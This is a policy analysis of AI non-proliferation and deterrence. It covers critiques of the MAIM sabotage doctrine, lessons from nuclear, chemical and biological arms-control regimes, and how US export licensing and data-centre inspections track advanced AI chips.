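The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear superpower can attack without being destroyed in return. But nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation, while under MAIM a state attacks before its rival has finished its weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want it to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is more stable and easier to verify.

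Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that threatens sabotage:

- China expects a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70% likely).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war (60%).

These figures multiply to about 25%. They are one researcher's judgement, but they show how many conditions must hold. Published criticism of MAIM mostly concerns the last two.

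### Can rivals see a dangerous project in time?

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the fullest case that governments can't reliably track rivals' AI progress without inspecting them. A government that counts chips and data centres can miss advances in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built for far less than its American competitors were spending, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

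Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to superintelligence, or might miss a new model design that put China ahead. A government that fears being permanently dominated will regard a missed threat as the worse mistake, so it will be inclined to attack on thin evidence. Its rival knows this and may decide to attack first. More spying does not necessarily help, because the methods that reveal how far a laboratory has got can also be used to steal its secrets, and the other side cannot tell which the spies are after.

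Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say most projections allow months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to act.

That is a better answer to the worry about a breakthrough over a weekend than to the worry about false alarms. Thousands of automated AI researchers would need a very large data centre, which satellites would probably find. Intelligence agencies would still struggle to tell what it was computing, because a data centre that automates AI research may look much the same from outside as one that answers customers' questions.

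### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of something a rival should not tolerate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in April 2025, David Abecassis objects that a government waiting for this would be reacting as late as it could. Companies also approach this point gradually, as each new model does a little more of their researchers' work, so the rival never has a clear reason to act. Strategists call this problem salami slicing.

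Moving the line earlier to catch dangerous projects would also catch ordinary commercial ones, because a model built to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research. A foreign government has to judge these projects from a distance, although even developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and people often find ways to get more out of a model after training.

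Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. Governments could clarify their limits through regular talks, and if the talks failed, the first small acts of sabotage would show that a state had gone too far. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, and that this uncertainty makes it more careful.

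The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice if an attack brought down the American power grid, and NATO can follow an aircraft on radar, but with automated AI research a rival may be unsure where the limit lies and whether anyone has crossed it. Abecassis would rather tie deterrence to things that are easier to monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. He accepts that this would delay some benefits of AI. It would also bring MAIM close to the limits on compute that its inventors hoped to avoid negotiating.

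### Would threats keep the peace?

Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a threat of sabotage would be believable. They point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the American nuclear posture of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a serious cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering sabotage might well prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, and two colleagues there had criticised MAIM earlier, warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other so intensely that a misreading could start a war. Mazarr also argues that neither country could strike the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

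Sabotage might also fail to stop a rival from developing AI. In the war games that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, only more slowly. If a government believes that superintelligence would bring it lasting dominance, the threat of a delay is unlikely to deter it. Its rival would have to threaten things unrelated to AI, and such threats are more likely to lead to escalation.

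Hendrycks and Khoja think this standard is too strict. Even a state determined to build superintelligence would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions. On escalation, they regard the bid for dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. They concede that few people see it that way yet, but note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

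If they are right, MAIM could slow a race and make it more cautious, but unlike a moratorium, it would not hold both sides at a known level of AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate a world governed by threats of sabotage as low-risk for misuse, medium for loss of control and high for war. They favour an internationally agreed halt, so they are not neutral, but Mazarr has no such preference and sees a similar risk of war.

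Some critics reject the fear behind MAIM. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) treats the idea of a preventive strike against superintelligence as an example of AI hype. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, in some fields long before others, so that no single moment would give one country absolute power. He wants both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence, keep up with each other's progress, and above all make their societies and data centres more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller, also relies on resilience, whereas MAIM requires data centres to stay vulnerable.

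### Locks that keep out thieves but not spies

Leaving projects exposed to a rival conflicts with the non-proliferation half of the plan. Barnett and Scher note that security at the leading laboratories would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival states to see what the laboratories are doing and interfere. One of Delaney's suggestions for governments that want MAIM to work is not to pursue the highest level of security.

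A suitable middle level of security may exist, since intelligence services have far more resources than criminal gangs. But AI is getting better at finding weaknesses in software, and the difference may shrink as criminals gain access to such tools. A comment defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's article counts stealing a rival's weights as a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Such a theft would also give outsiders a second place to steal the model from.

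Tighter security has dangers too. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The United States and China might want to deny Russia advanced AI, but Russia has nuclear weapons and could respond to being shut out.

### Inspection comes later

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to eventually rely on more than spies. They propose verifying the location of chips and inspecting data centres with the help of AI, which could reveal less to the other side than human inspectors would. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, "but more stable forms include verification and enforcement". They expect deterrence to lead to these more stable forms, because states that can already threaten each other's projects have a reason to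 accept inspections and a way to punish violations.

Abecassis argues that this reasoning is circular. A state is supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but its threat is believable only if it can monitor the red line, which requires inspections. The state can avoid this problem only if espionage reveals enough to support its first threats. Espionage may reveal something as large as a new data centre, but it is much less likely to reveal the details of what researchers are doing inside.

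Most participants in the debate agree on the eventual goal. Delaney thinks that whether a MAIM regime could last for years "depends crucially on verification", because without it each side would be under pressure to break out first. Wildeford and Delaney reject MAIM as a prediction but support the plan's measures against proliferation. The disagreement with supporters of a treaty is mainly about order and scope. Hendrycks and colleagues would begin with non-proliferation against rogue actors and deterrence between superpowers, then add inspections as they become possible. They do not claim that denying AI to outsiders removes the need to check on a rival.

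### Why the argument stops at spread

Hendrycks and colleagues needed MAIM because even perfect non-proliferation would not affect the race between the United States and China. The argument for non-proliferation without inspection relies on self-interest, since a state that lets a bioweapons model escape puts its own population at risk. That argument cannot simply be extended to limits on a state's own AI, because a state that secretly breaks such a limit may gain an advantage over everyone else, so its rival cannot rely on its self-interest. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore relies on threats, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes verification central because the parties do not trust each other.

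The one exception is if both governments were convinced that superintelligence would escape their control. Breaking the limit would then hurt the state that broke it, so each would have its own reason to stop. How convinced they would have to be depends on how bad they thought losing control would be compared with how good dominance would be. If a government thought the loss would be as large as the gain, it would hold back only if it considered loss of control more likely than not. If it thought the loss would be three times as large, a probability above 25% would be enough.

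Even then, it would have to believe that its rival was holding back too. If it expected the rival to build superintelligence anyway, its own restraint would not protect it from the disaster, and it might prefer to risk a system it had built itself.

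## What nuclear, chemical, biological and missile controls show

Governments have spent more than half a century trying to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of the missiles that carry them. Some of their arrangements depend on international inspectors. Others are supplier groups, whose members make sensitive goods and agree on whom not to sell them to. One treaty depends on little more than its members' promises to comply. The table starts with the regimes that rely most on inspection.

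| Regime and starting year | What it controls | Who checks | A success | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty with safeguards (1970) | Nuclear material in states that have renounced the bomb | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspectors confirmed that South Africa had dismantled its bombs | Iraq worked on a bomb in secret before 1991 |
| Additional Protocol (1997) | Undeclared nuclear work in states that accept the protocol | IAEA inspectors with wider access | South Korea admitted secret enrichment experiments in 2004 | Iran stopped applying it in 2006 and again in 2021 |
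| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Chemical weapons, and industrial chemicals that could go into them | Inspectors from the convention's own organisation | Members had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023 | Syria used sarin in 2017, four years after joining |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | Exports of nuclear technology | Members' export officials, plus IAEA inspectors in the buyer's plants | Romania could not buy a full plant for extracting plutonium | The Khan network sold centrifuge technology to three states |
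| Australia Group (1985) | Exports of chemicals, germs and equipment useful for weapons | Members' export officials | Members closed gaps in their rules that Iraq had exploited | A Japanese cult bought the ingredients for sarin inside Japan, a member |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and of their parts | Members' export officials | Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile | North Korea, a non-member, sold missiles to Iran and Pakistan |
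| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Biological weapons in all member states | Nobody | No state openly keeps such weapons | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |

### Counting nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only five members to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. *The Nuclear Club* recounts that the treaty closed this group to newcomers as of New Year's Day 1967. All other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear work, and in return they can get help with nuclear energy.

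The inspections, known as safeguards, work much like an audit. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how each plant sends the agency an itemised list of its nuclear material, with the type, form, quantity and location of everything it holds. Inspectors then check whether the books balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

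If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships out 80 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find only 512 kg, the missing 8 kg is the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out a bomb. Analysts also compare the state's reports with trade data, scientific papers and news articles. The agency draws a conclusion about each country roughly once a year.

Inspectors detected that North Korea had made a false declaration, but the response failed. Samples taken in 1992 showed that the country had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused inspectors access to two suspect sites, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

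Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept its declared nuclear material in order while working on a bomb elsewhere, partly in buildings close to the ones inspectors visited. The IAEA responded to this weakness in its audits with the Additional Protocol. States that accept it also report on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The protocol lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take samples that may reveal undeclared work. Like the original safeguards, a register of declared AI chips would miss whatever was not declared.

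### Denial without inspectors

None of the three supplier groups has inspectors of its own. Their members agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each government decides which exports to license. The Australia Group grew out of Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s, when Iraq bought ingredients for chemical weapons from Western companies and could turn to whichever country had the loosest rules.

Export controls don't require a rival's cooperation, but export officials see only the goods that are declared at a border. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, bought its chemicals in Japan, so it never needed an export licence.

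The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan showed that a smuggler could spread nuclear technology to several countries. In the 1970s he took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to the enrichment industry, and used them to build up Pakistan's nuclear programme. His network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using front companies in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia. Western spies eventually penetrated the network, and in October 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Libya renounced its weapons programme. It had bought crates of equipment and a bomb design but had no working enrichment plant.

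The Nuclear Suppliers Group relies on inspection as well as export denial. It expects most buyers to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they built themselves, before its members will sell them a reactor.

### Two bans that cover everyone

The Biological Weapons Convention applies to strong and weak states alike, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

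Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that the great powers signed an unverifiable ban on biological weapons because they already had a better weapon, the nuclear bomb. British analysts thought biological weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb", so a rival that cheated would not upset the balance of power. The ban also helped the great powers by discouraging poorer states from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

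The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who visit member countries including the United States and Russia. They oversaw the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons but could not guarantee that members had declared everything. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The next year, attackers used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the attackers as Russian military intelligence officers.

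The Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest case of leading states accepting international inspection on the same terms as everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning about biological weapons also applies here, since states with nuclear arsenals did not need nerve gas for their security. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power would find AI much harder to give up than nerve gas.

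### Why the superpowers cooperated

In 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought eight more states might have nuclear weapons within ten years, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Three of the eight, China, Israel and India, had them by the end of 1974. More than 30 states have explored the option, but only ten have built a bomb.

Scholars long gave two explanations for this restraint. The first is that most states gave up the bomb in a "grand bargain" because they preferred a world in which their neighbours gave it up too. The second is that the superpowers formed a cartel and forced everyone else to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that each explanation is incomplete without the other.

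Some invented numbers show why. Suppose stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 100 to each superpower, and holding back one determined state takes resources worth 20. Holding back 30 states would take 600, three times what the policy is worth to both superpowers together. If 25 of the 30 give up nuclear weapons voluntarily, holding back the other five takes only 100, or 50 from each superpower. But the 25 will do so only if they expect the superpowers to stop the five, because otherwise they risk facing nuclear-armed neighbours without nuclear weapons of their own.

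The superpowers also have to act together. If one stops contributing, the other must bear the full 100 and gains nothing from the policy. The one that stops may even strengthen its own alliances by letting friendly states arm. Coe and Vaynman therefore describe the arrangement as collusion, in which each superpower helps keep states from arming and trusts the other not to exploit it.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers changed their position on proliferation because of what happened when their allies acquired nuclear weapons. France became a more difficult member of NATO, and China fell out with the Soviet Union, so both superpowers came to see proliferation as a threat to their own alliances. To test this theory, Coe and Vaynman assembled data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke its rules. The reactions supported their predictions, and they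 conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had disputed.

The data are better evidence that the superpowers enforced the treaty than of their reasons for doing so. In Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China was decisive. He thinks the Soviet Union worried mostly about a nuclear-armed West Germany, and that the United States changed course once Soviet missiles could reach it and a war started by an ally became far more dangerous. *Into the bargain*, a history of the negotiations, gives more credit to states without nuclear weapons, which won concessions in the treaty's text, but still treats superpower cooperation as necessary, though not sufficient.

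A similar arrangement for AI would need the United States and China to restrain their own partners and companies as well as their enemies. It would also need most other governments to expect the few holdouts to fail.

### When suppliers compete

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) explains the same history through trade. In her theory, buyers want the bomb, suppliers want sales, and great powers try to limit what the suppliers sell. The most dangerous goods are enrichment plants, which can turn uranium into bomb material, and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel.

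When suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against one another. With ten suppliers and four bidding at a time, it can arrange 210 different contests. Each supplier knows it will lose the sale if its terms are stricter than its rivals', so prices fall and safeguards weaken. If the suppliers form a cartel, agree not to sell the most dangerous plants and attach the same conditions to everything else, the buyer can no longer use one supplier's offer to get looser terms from another.

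India used the open market for nuclear technology skilfully. In the 1950s it let American officials know what the Soviet Union might offer, and let British officials know about its talks with France. Britain supplied the design for its first research reactor, and Canada and the United States worked together to sell it another. The United States and the Soviet Union both opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, but each wanted to make the sale because it feared the other would be less careful. India used the Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology to produce the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974.

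India's nuclear test prompted supplier countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Like India, Romania had been seeking civilian nuclear technology from abroad that could also help it build a bomb. Its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had assured Canadian officials that if his country ever built one, "we certainly won't do it together with Canada, we will do it alone". In 1978 a French company sold Romania shielded chambers for handling used fuel, and in 1985 scientists used them to extract plutonium. But by then the suppliers had tightened their rules, and Romania could not get the foreign help it needed to build a full-scale plant. It dropped the effort after Ceaușescu fell from power in 1989.

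Gheorghe thinks a cartel works best when one great power dominates and can discipline the suppliers, and worst when several great powers are intense rivals. With two great powers, it falls in between and works better when their rivalry is mild. She identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and compared the market in each period with the number of new nuclear states. The periods differ in length, so the last column converts her counts to a rate.

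| Period | Great powers | New nuclear states | New states per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1, while South Africa gave up its weapons | 0.4 |

The rate falls as the theory predicts, but ten cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Early (2020) suggests that the treaties and controls simply matured, or that suppliers learned from India's test what was unsafe to sell. He says a new period with several rival great powers will be a better test, because Gheorghe expects proliferation to rise sharply then, which the other explanations do not predict.

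That test had begun by 2019, when the United States, Russia and China were arguing over whether to admit India and Pakistan to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China was selling reactors to Pakistan against the group's rules. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry is now eroding the whole non-proliferation regime. Perry World House (2026) reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without an agreed document.

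The theory applies differently to AI chips and AI models. A few companies in the United States and friendly states dominate advanced chip production, so the conditions for a cartel are nearly met. The main suppliers of models are American and Chinese companies, whose governments are rivals. A state or group that wants a capable open-weight model is in a better position than India was in the 1950s, because it does not have to bargain for one.

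### Whom the inspectors visit

Emery-Xu and colleagues use nuclear history to argue that non-proliferation can complement or replace verification, because it is "built to circumvent the need for invasive verification". They write that tracking goods between countries is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside them. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth state to get the bomb changes the balance of power much less than the first did. Great powers also find such a regime easy to support because it protects their lead.

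The argument holds only for the nuclear superpowers, which did not have to submit to inspection by each other. In the IAEA's early years, the Soviet Union and its allies refused to open their facilities because they feared Western governments would exploit what inspectors learned. The Non-Proliferation Treaty accommodated that fear by letting the five recognised nuclear states choose which facilities to open. Nearly all other countries, including Japan and West Germany, had to accept inspections and account for all their nuclear material.

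The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the superpowers free to build more nuclear weapons. The nuclear states together had fewer than 40,000 warheads in 1970 and more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s. The superpowers limited their arsenals through separate agreements.

Emery-Xu and colleagues say there is no clear precedent for major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacks a ready substitute. The ban on intermediate-range missiles is consistent with this, because both sides could still reach the same targets with other missiles. It also shows that rivals will sometimes accept intrusive inspection, such as a scanner at a Soviet factory gate, when they can do without the weapon.

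Besides denying supplies, the United States pressed or persuaded states to end their nuclear programmes. Bell (2023) lists West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among them. The United States could promise to defend some of these states, which reduced their need for a bomb, or threaten to withdraw its protection. The regime also had to compensate the states it excluded. For AI, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest letting excluded states use advanced models over the internet without giving them the models themselves.

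### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They object that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that nobody can control its ingredients the way plutonium and enriched uranium are controlled, and that its strategic value rises gradually. Getting even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a state's position, whereas a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful.

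The range of uses matters because a regime has to separate what it permits from what it forbids. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so the United States can offer it fuel in exchange for a promise to do neither. AI has no such division between civil and military programmes. Chemistry also has many uses, but chemical controls still work to some extent because they single out certain ingredients and equipment. An AI regime could likewise single out models with particular dangerous abilities or very large stocks of chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that this becomes difficult or impossible if the chips an ordinary economy depends on are also enough for dangerous AI.

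Horowitz and Kahn agree that chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. But they doubt that the two are closely comparable, because smugglers already get advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Belfield is more optimistic. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), he proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on existing export controls and support an international agency for monitoring AI.

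Khan's network evaded nuclear controls, yet most states still have no bomb, so smuggling alone does not mean that non-proliferation fails. The larger difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how soon a buyer can use the goods. Libya had a weapon design and crates of parts but would have needed years to produce a weapon, whereas someone with stolen model weights and a few suitable chips can run the model the same day.

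Horowitz and Kahn think export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, but do not stop a technology from spreading altogether. Some nuclear controls also worked by delay, holding Romania back until it had a government that no longer wanted the bomb. A similar delay would help less with AI if the relevant abilities keep getting cheaper, because the next government or terrorist group could obtain them more easily than the last.

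Their point about gradual value applies mainly to competition between states. For terrorism, there may be something close to a threshold, the point at which a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Leading states have no obvious level at which they would be content to stop. Once each superpower could survive a nuclear attack and strike back, another warhead added little to its security, which helped the two sides agree on reductions. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation might be enough for AI if the rewards of taking further risks level off in the same way. If they don't, a small group of AI powers could still race each other into disaster.

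Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards like those for medicines and civil aviation. Such standards can make products safer when companies and governments want to comply, but they would do little to stop a group seeking a weapon.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, object to the effort non-proliferation requires. For nuclear weapons, it took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Perry World House reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to bargain away its programme have not succeeded so far. Nuclear enforcers could at least concentrate on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but Kapoor and Narayanan expect determined rivals to match the best AI models within months.

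Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments would have to license models and restrict open-weight releases to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, and might end up controlling where researchers can work. Governments would then face the same demands over the next powerful digital technology. Kapoor and Narayanan would focus instead on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks. They want governments to help hospitals, schools and power grids find weaknesses in their software, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

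The burdens of enforcement have to be weighed against the harm it prevents. For nuclear weapons, that harm could be a nuclear war involving states that would otherwise have acquired the bomb. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that restricting access to advanced AI might help for a short time, and a few months could be enough to fix some of the software that a new model can attack.

Their own programme for biology includes a good deal of denial. Screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials keep the ingredients of a weapon from people who might misuse them, much as the Australia Group tries to. These controls have an advantage over controls on models, because nobody can copy a physical sample by downloading it. But they cannot help against cyberattacks, which require only software and a connection to the target.

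## Keeping chips from spreading, and the inspection this needs

AI chips are easier to withhold than software because they cannot be downloaded and very few factories can make them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. To enforce these rules, it has to find out where chips go after a sale. It does this without sending inspectors into Chinese AI laboratories, and much of the work takes place in countries that are not its rivals.

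The table lists the checks on a chip at each stage from the factory to the scrapyard. Some are already part of American export rules. Others have only been proposed, either in a bill called the Chip Security Act or in the licensing scheme in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

| Stage | Question to settle | Who checks | What the buyer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | How many chips come out, and who ordered them? | Chipmakers and their governments | Nothing |
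| Export licence | How powerful is the chip, and who will use it? | The exporter, a testing laboratory and licensing officials | Its security measures and some of its customers |
| Resale or rental | Who controls the chip now? | The seller and licensing officials | The other party to the deal |
| End-use check | Is the chip at the licensed address? | Visiting officials, or a computer that sends the chip a signal | The inside of a data centre, or only a rough location |
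| Disposal | Has the chip gone out of use for good? | The owner and visiting officials | Proof of destruction |

### Production and chipmaking tools

Barnett writes that the few plants that make high-end AI chips depend on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. A government that wants to count new chips has only a few companies to question. Even researchers with no inspection powers can make an estimate. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, written for Epoch AI, Emberson added up the chips of all the major designers and found that their total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

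Counting chips at these plants would achieve little if China could make as many as it needed, so the United States also restricts sales of chipmaking tools. Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. But companies in allied countries make some of the tools, so their governments have to refuse China too. The MATCH Act, part of the American defence bill of December 2026, would press them to do so. Lawmakers have softened the measure, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can currently buy. Beijing protested in July, when Congress moved to add chip measures to the bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as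 threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

China's own chip output is hard to estimate. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Chinese-made chips dominated the domestic market by August 2026. Yet Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips, together with chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet, probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Both can be true, because neither smuggled nor rented chips show up in ordinary sales inside China. If Grunewald is right, domestic chips supply at most a little over half of the total, and less after subtracting legal imports. Controls on chipmaking tools might reduce that share, but controls on finished chips cannot.

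### The export licence and the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips companies may export. It used to refuse licences by default for powerful AI chips bound for China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, argued in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology.

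The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the new policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews license applications case by case for chips that fall below two limits. A chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its own memory, must be under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Its "total processing performance" must be under 21,000. This score is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

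The exporter also has to meet conditions that have little to do with speed. It may sell China no more than half as many of a chip as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, or a sample of them, before each shipment leaves. The Chinese buyer must explain how it guards its data centre and screens its own customers, and must limit who can rent the chips to train or run models. The application must list any remote users who are based in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. BIS plans to confirm parts of this routinely, "using any methods it deems appropriate".

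To buy chips under a license, a Chinese cloud company has to tell a rival government how it protects them and who uses them. If it refuses, it goes without the chips, so the exporting state has a power over buyers that it lacks over a rival's own laboratories. A complete ban would have required no such disclosure from Chinese companies.

BIS quickly approved licences for more than 879,000 AI chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If the 50% cap applied to all of those chips, American customers would have to receive at least 1.76 million of the same products before the last one could be shipped to China.

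Few of the approved H200s had shipped by the summer. The records carry the note "Approved, not shipped", and Kessler told Congress in July that H200 exports had been minimal, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported. James describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that the Chinese government grants case by case. The US reportedly allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. The Chinese government may therefore have kept more H200s out of the country in 2026 than the US government did.

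The sales also bring in money for the US government. President Trump put a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. A chip made in Taiwan can incur this duty when it enters the United States for testing on its way to China.

### Resale, rental and disposal

Once a buyer has the chips, the exporter depends on that buyer's honesty. The January rule presumes refusal of licences to re-export H200s to China from a third country, but this doesn't stop smugglers, who don't apply for licences. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already in circulation. Smuggled chips may leave none of the financial and supply-chain records that investigators usually follow.

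Renting out chips can defeat export controls even if the chips never move. Grunewald describes Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China, which spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers and rented them to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. An inspector who visited the rented servers would have found them where they were supposed to be, though investigators also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling.

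The December defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. To enforce that, officials would need to know who is using a data centre's machines, so operators would have to identify their customers much as banks do. But a customer may use a front company. If names prove unreliable, officials will want to know what the customer is computing, and checking that would be close to the workload monitoring that makes arms control between rivals difficult.

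Disposal is a smaller gap, but it grows as data centres replace their equipment. An old chip that is too slow or too expensive to use for frontier training can still run a finished model. Officials can confirm that old chips are unusable while learning almost nothing else about the owner, so this check is among the least invasive.

### Visiting a data centre

An inspector does not have to look at every chip. Each one can carry its own serial number, and a random sample of the numbers on the licence is usually enough. If a share *m* of the chips has gone missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is about

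1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Suppose a site should hold 10,000 chips but 500 are missing, so *m* is 5%. An inspector who checks a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of detecting the loss. If only 100 are missing, a sample of 60 will reveal the loss less than half the time, and the inspector needs to check about 300 chips for a 95% chance.

Such visits would not need a large inspectorate. If 1,000 foreign data centres held controlled chips, and two officers spent three working days at each one every year, the visits would take 6,000 working days, or the time of about 27 full-time officers. The inputs are invented, and the estimate leaves out travel, investigations of front companies and negotiating access to other countries. Licensing also competes for attention. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff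 to approve H200 sales faster. More officers would help only if their superiors wanted them to find violations.

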